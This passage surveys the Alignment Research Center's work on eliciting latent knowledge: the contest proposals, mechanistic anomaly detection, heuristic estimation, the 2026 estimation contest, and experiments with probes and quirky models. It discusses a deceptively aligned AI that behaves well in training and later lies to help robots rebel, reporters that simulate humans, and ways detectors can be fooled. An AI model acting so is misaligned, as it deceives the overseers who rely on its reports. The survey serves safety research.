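Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest award of the first round, for a proposal based on continuity. For example, a thief might hide the theft behind a screen that shows a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth, the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of the camera's video.

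The proposal was to penalise a reporter if its answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. Very little changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answers for both, but a human simulator reports the theft nine times and then says that the diamond is safe.

It is hard to measure how much the world has changed. The simplest measure is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. But the predictor might store its conclusions as something like a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" changes the state only slightly but reverses the meaning. An honest translator's answers would then change sharply too, and the penalty might be larger for it than for the simulator.

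The builder could ask for a predictor that represents the world more smoothly, but small differences in the world itself can have large effects. For example, throwing a ball slightly harder can change which side of a wall it lands on, and so where it is a few seconds later. ARC had not seen or found a definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

### A summary without the video

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an entrant known only as P, proposed putting a compressor between the predictor and the reporter. The compressor reduces the predictor's state to a short summary, and the reporter receives only that summary. The summary must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but too little for another network to reconstruct the video. A reporter that cannot infer what was in the video should have difficulty predicting what a viewer would believe.

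The breaker responded by moving the cheating into the compressor. The compressor sees the whole state, so it can simulate the human before it writes the summary. It calculates the probability a person would assign to each possible set of answers, then records one set in a code that uses fewer bits for likelier sets. A set with probability 1/2 needs one bit, and a set with probability 1/1,024 needs ten. The resulting summary reveals nothing about the video beyond what follows from the answers. It is also shorter than a summary that would be useful for honest translation, because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that would mean nothing to a person.

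This is probably the weakest of the three counterexamples. Even 40 yes-or-no questions have more than a trillion possible sets of answers, so the breaker has to assume the compressor can find a shortcut. ARC acknowledged this, and expected the best compressor in practice to translate honestly in some places and simulate a human in others.

### How similar the proposals were

ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and said several contained ideas new to it. But most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC admitted it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be amongst different proposals". Its summary of the main families of proposals covered about 90 per cent of the entries.

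The entrants were hardly independent, because they had all been asked to start from the same report, with its two reporters and its list of failed penalties. ARC also told them in the contest rules that better data alone would probably not be enough, and that it was most interested in penalties based on a model's inner structure. The convergence is therefore good evidence about which approaches people reach when they start from the report, but weaker evidence that there are only a few natural ways to attack the problem and that ARC had already found most of them.

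### The forecast and the outcome

The report expressed hope of significant progress by the end of 2022, but Christiano's own estimates were more cautious. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25 per cent chance that major progress would change ARC's view of the problem within a year.

In an April 2022 update quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Xu said that after about nine months of work, ARC had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but had not found anything like a "core obstruction". Xu still thought a complete solution was plausible, with a chance of perhaps one in three. ARC would probably not settle for an easier problem until it found a fundamental reason the original was impossible, or had worked for a long time without tangible progress.

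By the end of the year, no one had found a solution or proved that none could exist. ARC could explain in detail why each proposal failed, but did not know whether a cleverer one would work. It had begun to turn to mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag an output that looks normal but was produced for an unusual reason. This idea was already present in the 2021 report, where ARC was most excited about asking why a reporter's answers were consistent, though it could not yet say what a "reason" was. A translator's answers would agree because they reflect the predictor's own structure, and a simulator's because it searches for a coherent story.

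### Whether a possible failure is enough

Critics objected that the worst-case rule rejects methods that might work. The game does not show which of two training methods is more likely to produce an honest reporter, which is what a developer choosing between them wants to know. It treats a method that fails only in a bizarre situation the same as one that would fail right away.

Christiano and colleagues replied that a method which works on today's systems may stop working soon after AI surpasses people, with little warning and no time to find another. They also thought the search could help even if it never produced a solution, because experimenters who know of a counterexample know what to watch for. They still saw a use for the failed strategies. If they had to protect people from a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat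 a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. One honest reporter could then expose a dangerous plan even if all the others were simulators.

That reply justifies using the worst case to find weaknesses, but it does not show how often they occur, and ARC did not claim to know. The post on counterexamples says that estimating the probability of each failure would be interesting, but does not attempt it. Finding out requires tests on real models, which other researchers later ran.

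Nate Soares of MIRI thought ELK avoided the hard part of alignment. He expected an AI's abilities to improve suddenly at some point, and not necessarily through gradient descent. The reporter might then be unable to interpret the AI's new concepts. A reporter that could interpret them would itself be a powerful system that people had to keep honest. ARC's worst case was broad enough to include very alien predictors, but ARC had done little work on predictors that learn or plan for themselves, so this objection remained largely unanswered.

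### A sharper problem without a solution

By the end of 2022, ELK was stalled, but the search for counterexamples had made the problem much more precise. The original goal, "make the AI tell the truth", was very vague. By the end of the contest, a researcher could test a new penalty within minutes by asking whether it still favoured the translator when simulating a human was simpler and faster than translating.

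Two people, with a few months of outside help, examined far more strategies than they could have built. This suggests that it helps to describe the exact failure a proposal must avoid, and to publish the failures so that others don't repeat them.

It gives less support to relying on counterexamples alone. When the existing pessimistic assumptions no longer produced a counterexample, the breaker could add another without showing that they were all compatible, so the standard for success kept rising. A proof that no strategy could work would have ended the search, but it would have required a definition of what a model knows, which ARC had put off writing.

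## How the Alignment Research Center moved from honest reporters to estimating failure rates

Near the end of 2022, ARC moved away from looking for a training method that would directly produce an honest reporter. It asked instead whether, when the camera shows a diamond, the picture comes about for the same reason as usual. This question required neither a reporter nor a definition of what a predictor knows. In 2025 ARC changed the question again, to how often a network's outputs would have some property, such as being catastrophic. It wanted to calculate this from the network's weights, with less computation than running the network on random inputs would take.

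### The normal reason for a picture of a diamond

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* presents the first new question as a strategy for the old problem. Suppose developers collect many cases in which the cameras show the diamond and they are sure it is there. In all of them, the predictor outputs millions of pixels that form a diamond, which several cameras show from consistent angles and which hardly changes from one moment to the next. Something in the network's weights must produce such a specific pattern. If the predictor works like a detailed simulation of physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

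Now a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video. The picture stays the same, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms has changed. The picture looks right only because the thief studied the original and built a fake that reflects light the same way. If the thief feeds the cameras a false picture instead, the explanation fails at another step, because the cameras no longer pick up light from the pedestal. The explanation would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot move them, but the theft is a large disturbance that happens to end in the same arrangement.

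Mechanistic anomaly detection turns this into a general test. Let f(x) be some feature of the network's output for the input x, such as how safe the diamond looks. An explanation accounts for the average of f on the trusted cases and for its variation around that average. The method flags a new input if the same explanation leaves too much of the difference between f(x) and the average unaccounted for. It would flag inputs that the network handles in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs look strange, whereas an ordinary anomaly detector looks for strange inputs. People only have to supply cases they are sure about, so it doesn't matter that they would mislabel the hard ones.

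ARC hoped that the method would also catch deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal. In ARC's example, a network trained to predict videos aims to maximise the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately during training to survive, but later gives a deliberately false answer that helps robots rebel. Its training answers varied with what it believed about the videos, while the false answer depends on its strategy, so an explanation of the training behaviour should not cover the false answer. If the method flagged that answer in time, developers could shut the system down and retrain it.

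The whole strategy depended on the word "explanation", which ARC could not yet define.

### Reasoning as if things were independent

Nobody expected to prove that a large network keeps track of diamonds. But mathematicians often have good reasons to believe things they cannot prove, and in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) ARC researchers tried to turn that kind of reasoning into an algorithm. A standard example is estimating how many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, there are below a million.

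1. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. Near a million, that is one in 13.8.
2. Presume that whether n is prime has nothing to do with whether n + 2 is. Near a million, the chance that both are prime is then about one in 191. Adding up the chances for all the numbers below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.
3. Now look for connections. If n is a prime above 2, it is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. On the other hand, if n is not a multiple of 3, n + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time, instead of a third of the time. This multiplies its chance by 3/4.
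4. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all later primes bring the total factor to about 1.32, and the estimate to about 8,250.

The true number is 8,169. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs, because the chances add up without limit. The estimate improves as people find more connections, but any new connection might change it, so the argument isn't a proof. ARC called this a heuristic argument. It wanted a general algorithm, a heuristic estimator, that would take any mathematical quantity and a set of such arguments and return the best estimate they support.

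We can treat computations in the same way. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 if "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true, where each x is a random bit. Each condition is true a quarter of the time, so presuming independence gives a 1/16 probability that the circuit outputs 1. The correct probability is 1/8, because the conditions share x₂. An explanation of the circuit's behaviour would include this shared bit.

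By late 2022 ARC had divided its work into three tasks:

- **Defining explanations.** This took about a third of its research. ARC thought its picture of heuristic arguments was already good enough to start on the rest.
- **Using them.** Another third went on splitting a behaviour into parts and measuring how far some of the parts account for a new instance. ARC began with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave, because there everyone knows which outputs have an abnormal cause. Other researchers later ran such tests on language models.
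- **Finding them.** Alignment Research Center researchers thought there was a good chance that this step would prove impossible, by their plan or any other.

### What the next two years exposed

The definition proved harder than expected. In a 2024 paper on iterated expectations, ARC researchers argued that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments it has been given imply that its estimate is 5 too low, the estimate should already be 5 higher. In symbols, if G(Y | π) is the estimate of Y given the arguments π, then G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) should be 0. Logical inductors satisfy a similar condition in the long run, but it is hard to tell whether a particular estimator satisfies the stronger versions that ARC wanted. The researchers also tried a more testable requirement, that the errors average out to zero over many problems, but they ran into obstacles on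 both problems they tried it on.

ARC took up a second use for explanations, which it called low-probability estimation. A system that causes a disaster once in a billion inputs will probably pass a million tests, yet it may receive a billion inputs within days of its release. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models would produce particular rare outputs. One kind of method searched for inputs that lead to the output and corrected for the bias this introduced. The other fitted a distribution to the network's internal values and extrapolated from it. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using the model's internals beat plain sampling. Searching for inputs worked better than extrapolating, although extrapolation was closer to what ARC had in mind.

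The third piece of work made ARC's underlying belief precise. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls this belief the no-coincidence principle, which says that if something happens that would be very unlikely according to a simple heuristic argument, there must be a structural reason for it. In early 2025 ARC turned a case of this principle into the computational no-coincidence conjecture.

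The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits in such a way that every output comes from exactly one input. Take a circuit on strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random scrambling, each of them has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so about 2ⁿ of them should do so. Call a circuit remarkable if none does. The chance of this is about one in e to the power 2ⁿ, which for n = 10 is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. The conjecture is that

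**there is a fast checking program V such that, for every remarkable circuit, some short piece of advice makes V accept the circuit, while for 99 per cent of random circuits no advice does.**

"Fast" and "short" mean that V's running time and the advice's length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. Because V may accept some circuits that are not remarkable, the advice only has to point out what makes the circuit unusual and need not amount to a proof. If the conjecture is false, some remarkable circuits have no reason that anyone could write down and check, and the same might be true of a network's dangerous behaviour. Even if the conjecture is true, ARC still has to find the advice.

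### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. He then wrote a series of posts on the obstacles he saw, and ARC drew attention to the series on its own website.

He doubted the no-coincidence principle even in mathematics. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected such grids to exist for every size divisible by 4, but he and his colleagues could find no simple argument that they do. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed a simple explanation for it.

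Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network has merely picked up. Given "Barack", a language model continues with "Obama". The reason lies in American political history, not in the weights, so an explanation of the network has to take the association as given. But someone could equally take "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as given, which is what the explanation was supposed to examine. Matolcsi knew of no rule that would allow the first assumption and exclude the second. Rewarding deeper explanations would not help. A network may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon goes round the Earth without having learned any theory that connects them. A method that searched for the connection might use up all its compute rediscovering Newton's laws before reaching the part of the network that matters for safety.

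Anomaly detection could also raise false alarms. Suppose the trusted cases contain only ordinary burglars, and one day a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots, which the vault's AI defeats with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but not for any reason found in the trusted cases. ARC proposed a way to tell this apart from tampering. If you undo half the steps of an honest plan, someone may steal the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with each other, whereas undoing half of a plan to tamper with the cameras may leave one showing a diamond and another an empty pedestal. Matolcsi pointed out that the thief may want to tamper with the cameras too. An honest plan would then include defending them, and undoing half of it would leave some cameras under the thief's control, so the honest plan would look like tampering. ARC acknowledged the weakness and had no solution.

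He also thought that a scheming AI might pass the test. If it behaves well in training and later betrays its developers, each time because that is the best way to gain power, it has acted for its usual reason both times. A practical objection was that ARC planned to build up the explanation while the network was training, so a company that kept improving an existing model would have to train a new one from scratch. ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, while Matolcsi put it at about zero.

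One ARC researcher replied that a framework for heuristic arguments that worked convincingly on neural networks would probably be useful for something, even as an intermediate result. After some discussion he conceded that no realistic application could avoid the problem of learned facts, but he thought the problem would be easier to solve once ARC had working explanations.

In its bolder reply of 2026, ARC no longer treated any fact about a pure computation as inexplicable. For instance, one should be able to work out from a chess program how much losing a queen reduces its chances of winning. Only facts about data from the outside world count as given, and the method should prefer simple ones, such as "'Obama' follows 'Barack'". It would not adopt "This model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. Unimportant details no longer take up space in the explanation,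 because the estimator uses its own running time to deal with them.

This answers the question of where to draw the line, though nobody has tested it. It also makes the plan more ambitious, because ARC now has to explain everything a network has learned, not only the parts that bear on safety. The reply acknowledges this and argues that the difficulty now lies in the earlier steps of the plan, but it does not solve the problem of false alarms.

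### A number to beat

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple plan for making an AI safe. Developers build a detector that decides whether each of the AI's outputs is catastrophic. They then train the AI to make catastrophes as rare as possible, while a second process searches for kinds of input that make them more common. The plan has two weak points. A sufficiently clever AI may fool the detector. And even with a perfect detector, the developers need to know how often it would go off, which they can't measure by sampling if it happens only once in a trillion inputs.

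ARC set out to solve the second problem and gave an example of how structure could help. Suppose the detector goes off only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If we know from the structure of the AI and the detector that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. We would need to sample about 10¹⁸ inputs to see even one catastrophe, but only about 3 million to estimate the three chances separately, at about a million inputs each.

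The estimate in this example assumes that the conditions are independent. If the second and third always hold when the first does, the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The accuracy of a method that multiplies probabilities therefore depends on how well it searches for such connections, as with the twin primes.

In 2025 ARC gave the general hope a definite form, the matching sampling principle. Averaging N random samples gives a squared error of about V/N, where V is the variance of the network's output. Write ε² for 1/N. The principle is that every network design has an estimator, and every network of that design has an explanation not much longer than its list of weights, such that for any ε the estimator, given the explanation,

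- takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs;
- has a squared error no larger, on average, than sampling that many inputs would give;
- is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

As it stands, this has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer and the estimator could copy it. ARC closed it by splitting the network's input into two parts, c and x, and drawing c at random only after the explanation is fixed. The estimator then has to give the network's average output over all x for that c. For example, c could be a position in a game and x the coin tosses that decide how play continues. If c has 100 bits, there are more than 10³⁰ possible questions, far too many for an explanation with a trillion entries to list the answers. An explanation that helps with most of them has to describe how the network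 works.

ARC's researchers use an example to explain why deduction should be able to keep up with sampling. They imagine a circuit with 100 input bits that should output 1 half the time according to a simple heuristic argument, but actually does so 49 per cent of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. It is too large to be chance across 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, so something about the circuit must account for it. Perhaps several parts of the circuit share inputs, as in the earlier example, and the explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and by luck the output is 1 for 502 of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify those bits, and the estimator can go through all 1,024 combinations. With time for only 512 of them, it would do only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that deduction can match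 sampling in general. ARC expects to do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

The third requirement is the least clear. Alignment Research Center researchers say they have no formal definition of "mechanistic", but their examples give some idea of it. Suppose an estimator starts with an estimate of 0 for the average output, then tries a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because nothing it knows about the structure connects those hundred inputs to the others. The *Mike's-Eye View* turns this into a rule against ever assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to every part of the network and to anything calculated from it, but it allows choosing at random which inputs to examine closely. It makes sense for an AI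 that might behave well on every input its developers think of testing, though it seems perverse for a harmless circuit.

ARC also has a version of the principle in which a second process builds the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. One reason to watch the training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code except what it does. If a finished network were scrambled like this, studying its weights would not reveal how it works, but an observer who saw each piece of structure appear during training might still have a record of it.

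### Random networks

ARC first tried the principle on a problem from geometry. Given k random directions in n-dimensional space, the task is to estimate the chance that a further random direction is within 90 degrees of all of them. If the k conditions, one for each direction, were independent, the answer would be 1/2ᵏ. For two directions at right angles this gives 1/4, which is correct, but if they are 60 degrees apart the answer is 1/3. ARC's algorithm takes the directions one at a time and keeps a polynomial that approximates the region where all the conditions so far hold. The algorithm is competitive with sampling in both theory and practice, and ARC extended the approach to random logical formulas and to a quantity called the permanent for random grids of 1s and −1s.

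The next problem was closer to AI. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, as they are before training, when the inputs follow a bell curve. An MLP is the simplest common kind of neural network. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer below by weights, adds them up, and applies a simple function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

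For a single neuron with a standard bell-curve input, a formula gives the average output after ReLU as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The average of 10,000 samples would typically miss this by about 0.006. In a whole network the inputs to later layers do not follow an exact bell curve, so Wu and colleagues describe them with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm works through the network in this way:

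1. It starts from the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. It follows them through each multiplication by weights, using a simple exact rule.
3. At each ReLU step it replaces the function with a polynomial that fits well where the neuron's values are likely to fall, and works out approximate new cumulants.
4. After the last layer it reports the averages.

It never runs the network on an input. Keeping cumulants of higher order makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

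For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the best version of this algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial functions in place of ReLU, and for errors small enough compared with the width. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their methods beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same error. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* focuses more on rare events. N samples give almost no information about probabilities far below 1/N. With about the same computation, the new algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent.

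These savings are in arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had made no serious attempt to speed up the code. The researchers also used their estimates to train one network to imitate another, but this did no better than ordinary training.

A more important limit is that the explanation is empty in both the geometry problem and the MLP problem. A random network has no structure to explain, so the results test only the estimator. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the inductive step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may matter a lot, and an algorithm that keeps only the low-order ones will miss them. ARC has reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the last set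 of weights is trained.

### Outsiders try to do better

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, invited anyone to improve on these methods. Contestants submitted programs that read the weights of random ReLU networks and estimated the average outputs of the last layer within a fixed number of arithmetic operations. They could use any method, including sampling. In ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers wrote that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

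The contest had a warm-up round and then two rounds with prizes of about $150,000 in total. The first prize round began on 18 June and kept the width at 256 but raised the number of layers from 8 to 32, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one contestant describes moving from an analytic estimator to a sampler that scored 23 times better.

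Depth was the main reason. In *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant collected the published results and found that the advantage of ARC's own third-order method over sampling fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The random weights are scaled so that signals neither grow nor fade as they pass through the network, so errors in the averages don't fade either. Wu and colleagues had similarly conjectured that, apart from constants, the squared error of a method that keeps cumulants up to order K would be at most (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Each extra order could therefore cut the error 64-fold in their main experiment, where L/n was 4/256, but only 8-fold in the June round, where it was 32/256.

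For the second round, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, which brings L/n back to 1/64. It said that the purpose was to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Another contestant, in *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, compared an analytic method with plain sampling on networks of many shapes, including the three used in the contest:

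| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Median error of the analytic method, as a multiple of plain sampling's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 0.11 |
| First prize round | 256 | 32 | 1.04 |
| Second prize round | 1,024 | 16 | 0.12 |

*Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, reports that a one-person team using third-order cumulants was in about tenth place on the public leaderboard in the second round, which closed on 17 October. That standing was provisional because AIcrowd decides the prizes by running each team's final program on networks nobody has seen.

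The organisers announced the rule change and the reason for it, and a 256-by-32 network is unusually narrow for its depth, which makes it less likely that they changed the rules just because their side lost. The contest still counts against any simple claim that deduction beats sampling. The *census* covers only published methods, so it misses those of the leading contestants in the June round, who had published nothing.

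Many of the best published entries combined sampling with calculations from the network's weights. One team used a quick calculation to sort neurons into those that almost always output 0, those that almost never do, and the uncertain ones, and used its samples on the last group. Such a program uses the weights to decide where to sample but still assumes that the inputs it tries are typical, so it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense. This doesn't affect the score, but it matters for one of the prizes. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC reserves the right to choose the winner at its discretion and says it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling.

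### Whether ELK moved

An ARC researcher wrote in *Competing with sampling* that in 2025 the organisation made conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since 2022. This is believable for the new question, since by May 2026 ARC had a theorem, working code and a public contest. ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but found the refinements that beat sampling only after it made beating sampling the goal.

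ARC made no such progress on the question it had asked in 2022. The *Mike's-Eye View*, one researcher's personal account from 2026, describes anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner". The researcher could not begin to say how the method would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Nobody had turned the hope into a well-defined conjecture. ARC also did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator.

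ARC therefore replaced ELK, and later replaced its replacement too. The original difficulty remains in the catastrophe detector. If an AI can fool the detector as the thief fooled the camera, even a perfect estimate only gives the rate at which the detector would flag a catastrophe. ARC plans to address this with anomaly detection. We also can't learn much about ELK from the results on random networks so far, because a network that has learned nothing has no knowledge to elicit.

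ARC started making progress again because it found a comparison that its methods could lose. It had to judge the ELK proposals by argument, but a program scored the 2026 contest, and within weeks people outside ARC had measured how quickly the cumulant methods get worse with depth. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account of a visit in December 2025, describes ELK as sensible philosophy but hard to translate into experiments on current models, a difficulty that doesn't arise when estimating the average output of an MLP.

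A measurable goal can draw effort towards whatever the measure covers. Sampling is a good baseline for an estimator, but comparing the two doesn't test whether an output came about for the right reason, and ARC still has no measure for that. The next real test is a trained network, where an explanation has to have some content. An ARC researcher wrote that good small examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

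## Eliciting latent knowledge by experiment

While ARC looked for a definition of "explanation", other researchers set aside its worst-case standard and studied what could be read out of existing language models, using methods that only had to work on those models. They could measure how well their methods worked, provided they had some way of knowing the right answers.

### Finding truth by its consistency

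A reporter trained on human labels may learn to say what the labellers believe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this by using no labels, relying instead on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A language model reads both, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the final word alone no longer separates the two groups. A probe, which here is little more than a weighted sum of the activations, then gives each text a probability of being true. If these are p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No",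 training looks for the weights that minimise the average of

**(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².**

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across ten sets of questions. The same models averaged 67.2 per cent when asked directly, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but one model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on that model stayed above 82 per cent.

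The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing some of the answers.

A year later Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss is not specific to knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The probabilities add up to 1 and the probe is fully confident, so both terms of the loss are zero.

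This proves that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and asked whether each review was positive. CCS and two other label-free methods did no better than chance at judging the reviews, and often sorted them by the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods learned to predict her opinion, which is a small version of ARC's human simulator. However, the prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, and with a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when her opinion was repeated several times. Without labels, the researchers could not have told which property a probe had found.

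Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, had a model label examples itself by searching for a set of labels that were logically consistent and that it could predict from one another. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on human ones for common misconceptions, school mathematics and judging helpfulness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods on three kinds of more difficult data. On politicians' statements, most methods picked up political leaning more readily than truth. Other tests used training sets in which nearly every example was correct, or mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no right answer. No method was reliable on any of the three, including methods that also trained on easier questions with labels.

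### Models that answer wrongly on cue

To test whether a probe can recover the truth from a model that says something else, researchers need a model that can be shown to have the right answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by training eight language models on each of twelve tasks. If the prompt contains the name Alice, the model answers correctly. If it contains Bob, the model makes a particular kind of mistake. On the addition task, for example, it then accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high.

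Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and probes trained to predict the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89 per cent. Both percentages measure recovered AUROC, which is not quite the same as recovered accuracy.

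The result depended on which layer was probed. Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output. CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when trained on all the questions, which is how a label-free method is supposed to be used.

### Looking for anomalies

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection. They recorded what the probes' outputs normally looked like on Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions where the outputs were far from normal. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95.

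That figure overstated the detectors' ability, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with sixteen Alice-like and sixteen Bob-like ones. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and were then tested on hard questions with twelve new names of each kind. Detection became harder on most tasks.

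Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A selection of their AUROC scores shows how much depended on the task:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
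| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Problems with the test setup explain some of the failures. In the science questions, over 99 per cent of the easy answers were "true" and over 99 per cent of the hard ones were "false", so everything in the test looked abnormal. Llama also never properly learned Bob's behaviour on that task, so there was nothing to detect. But it did learn to behave differently for Bob on the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still did badly.

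The best predictor of the detectors' success was how far apart the model's activations were, on average, for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts. Most of the detectors depended on that distance in some way, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The two sets of activations were closer together in Llama, the more capable model.

The non-profit research group EleutherAI, where much of this work took place, had hoped to do better by looking at how a model produces its answer. Its mechanistic methods estimated the effect on the answer of replacing the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between words. These methods did not consistently beat simple measurements of the activations. When detectors judged each question on its own, the best simple method averaged 0.87 on Mistral and the best mechanistic one 0.85. When detectors could compare a whole batch of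 test questions, the best simple and mechanistic methods averaged 0.94 and 0.86, respectively. The mechanistic methods did clearly better on one task, deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. After the results on Llama, EleutherAI put the work aside for the time being.

These experiments are evidence against the detectors that people have built. They provide less evidence about ARC's proposal, which relies on an explanation of why the model normally gives its answers. A detector that measures how unusual the activations are does not use such an explanation.

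### Asking a model about its own activations

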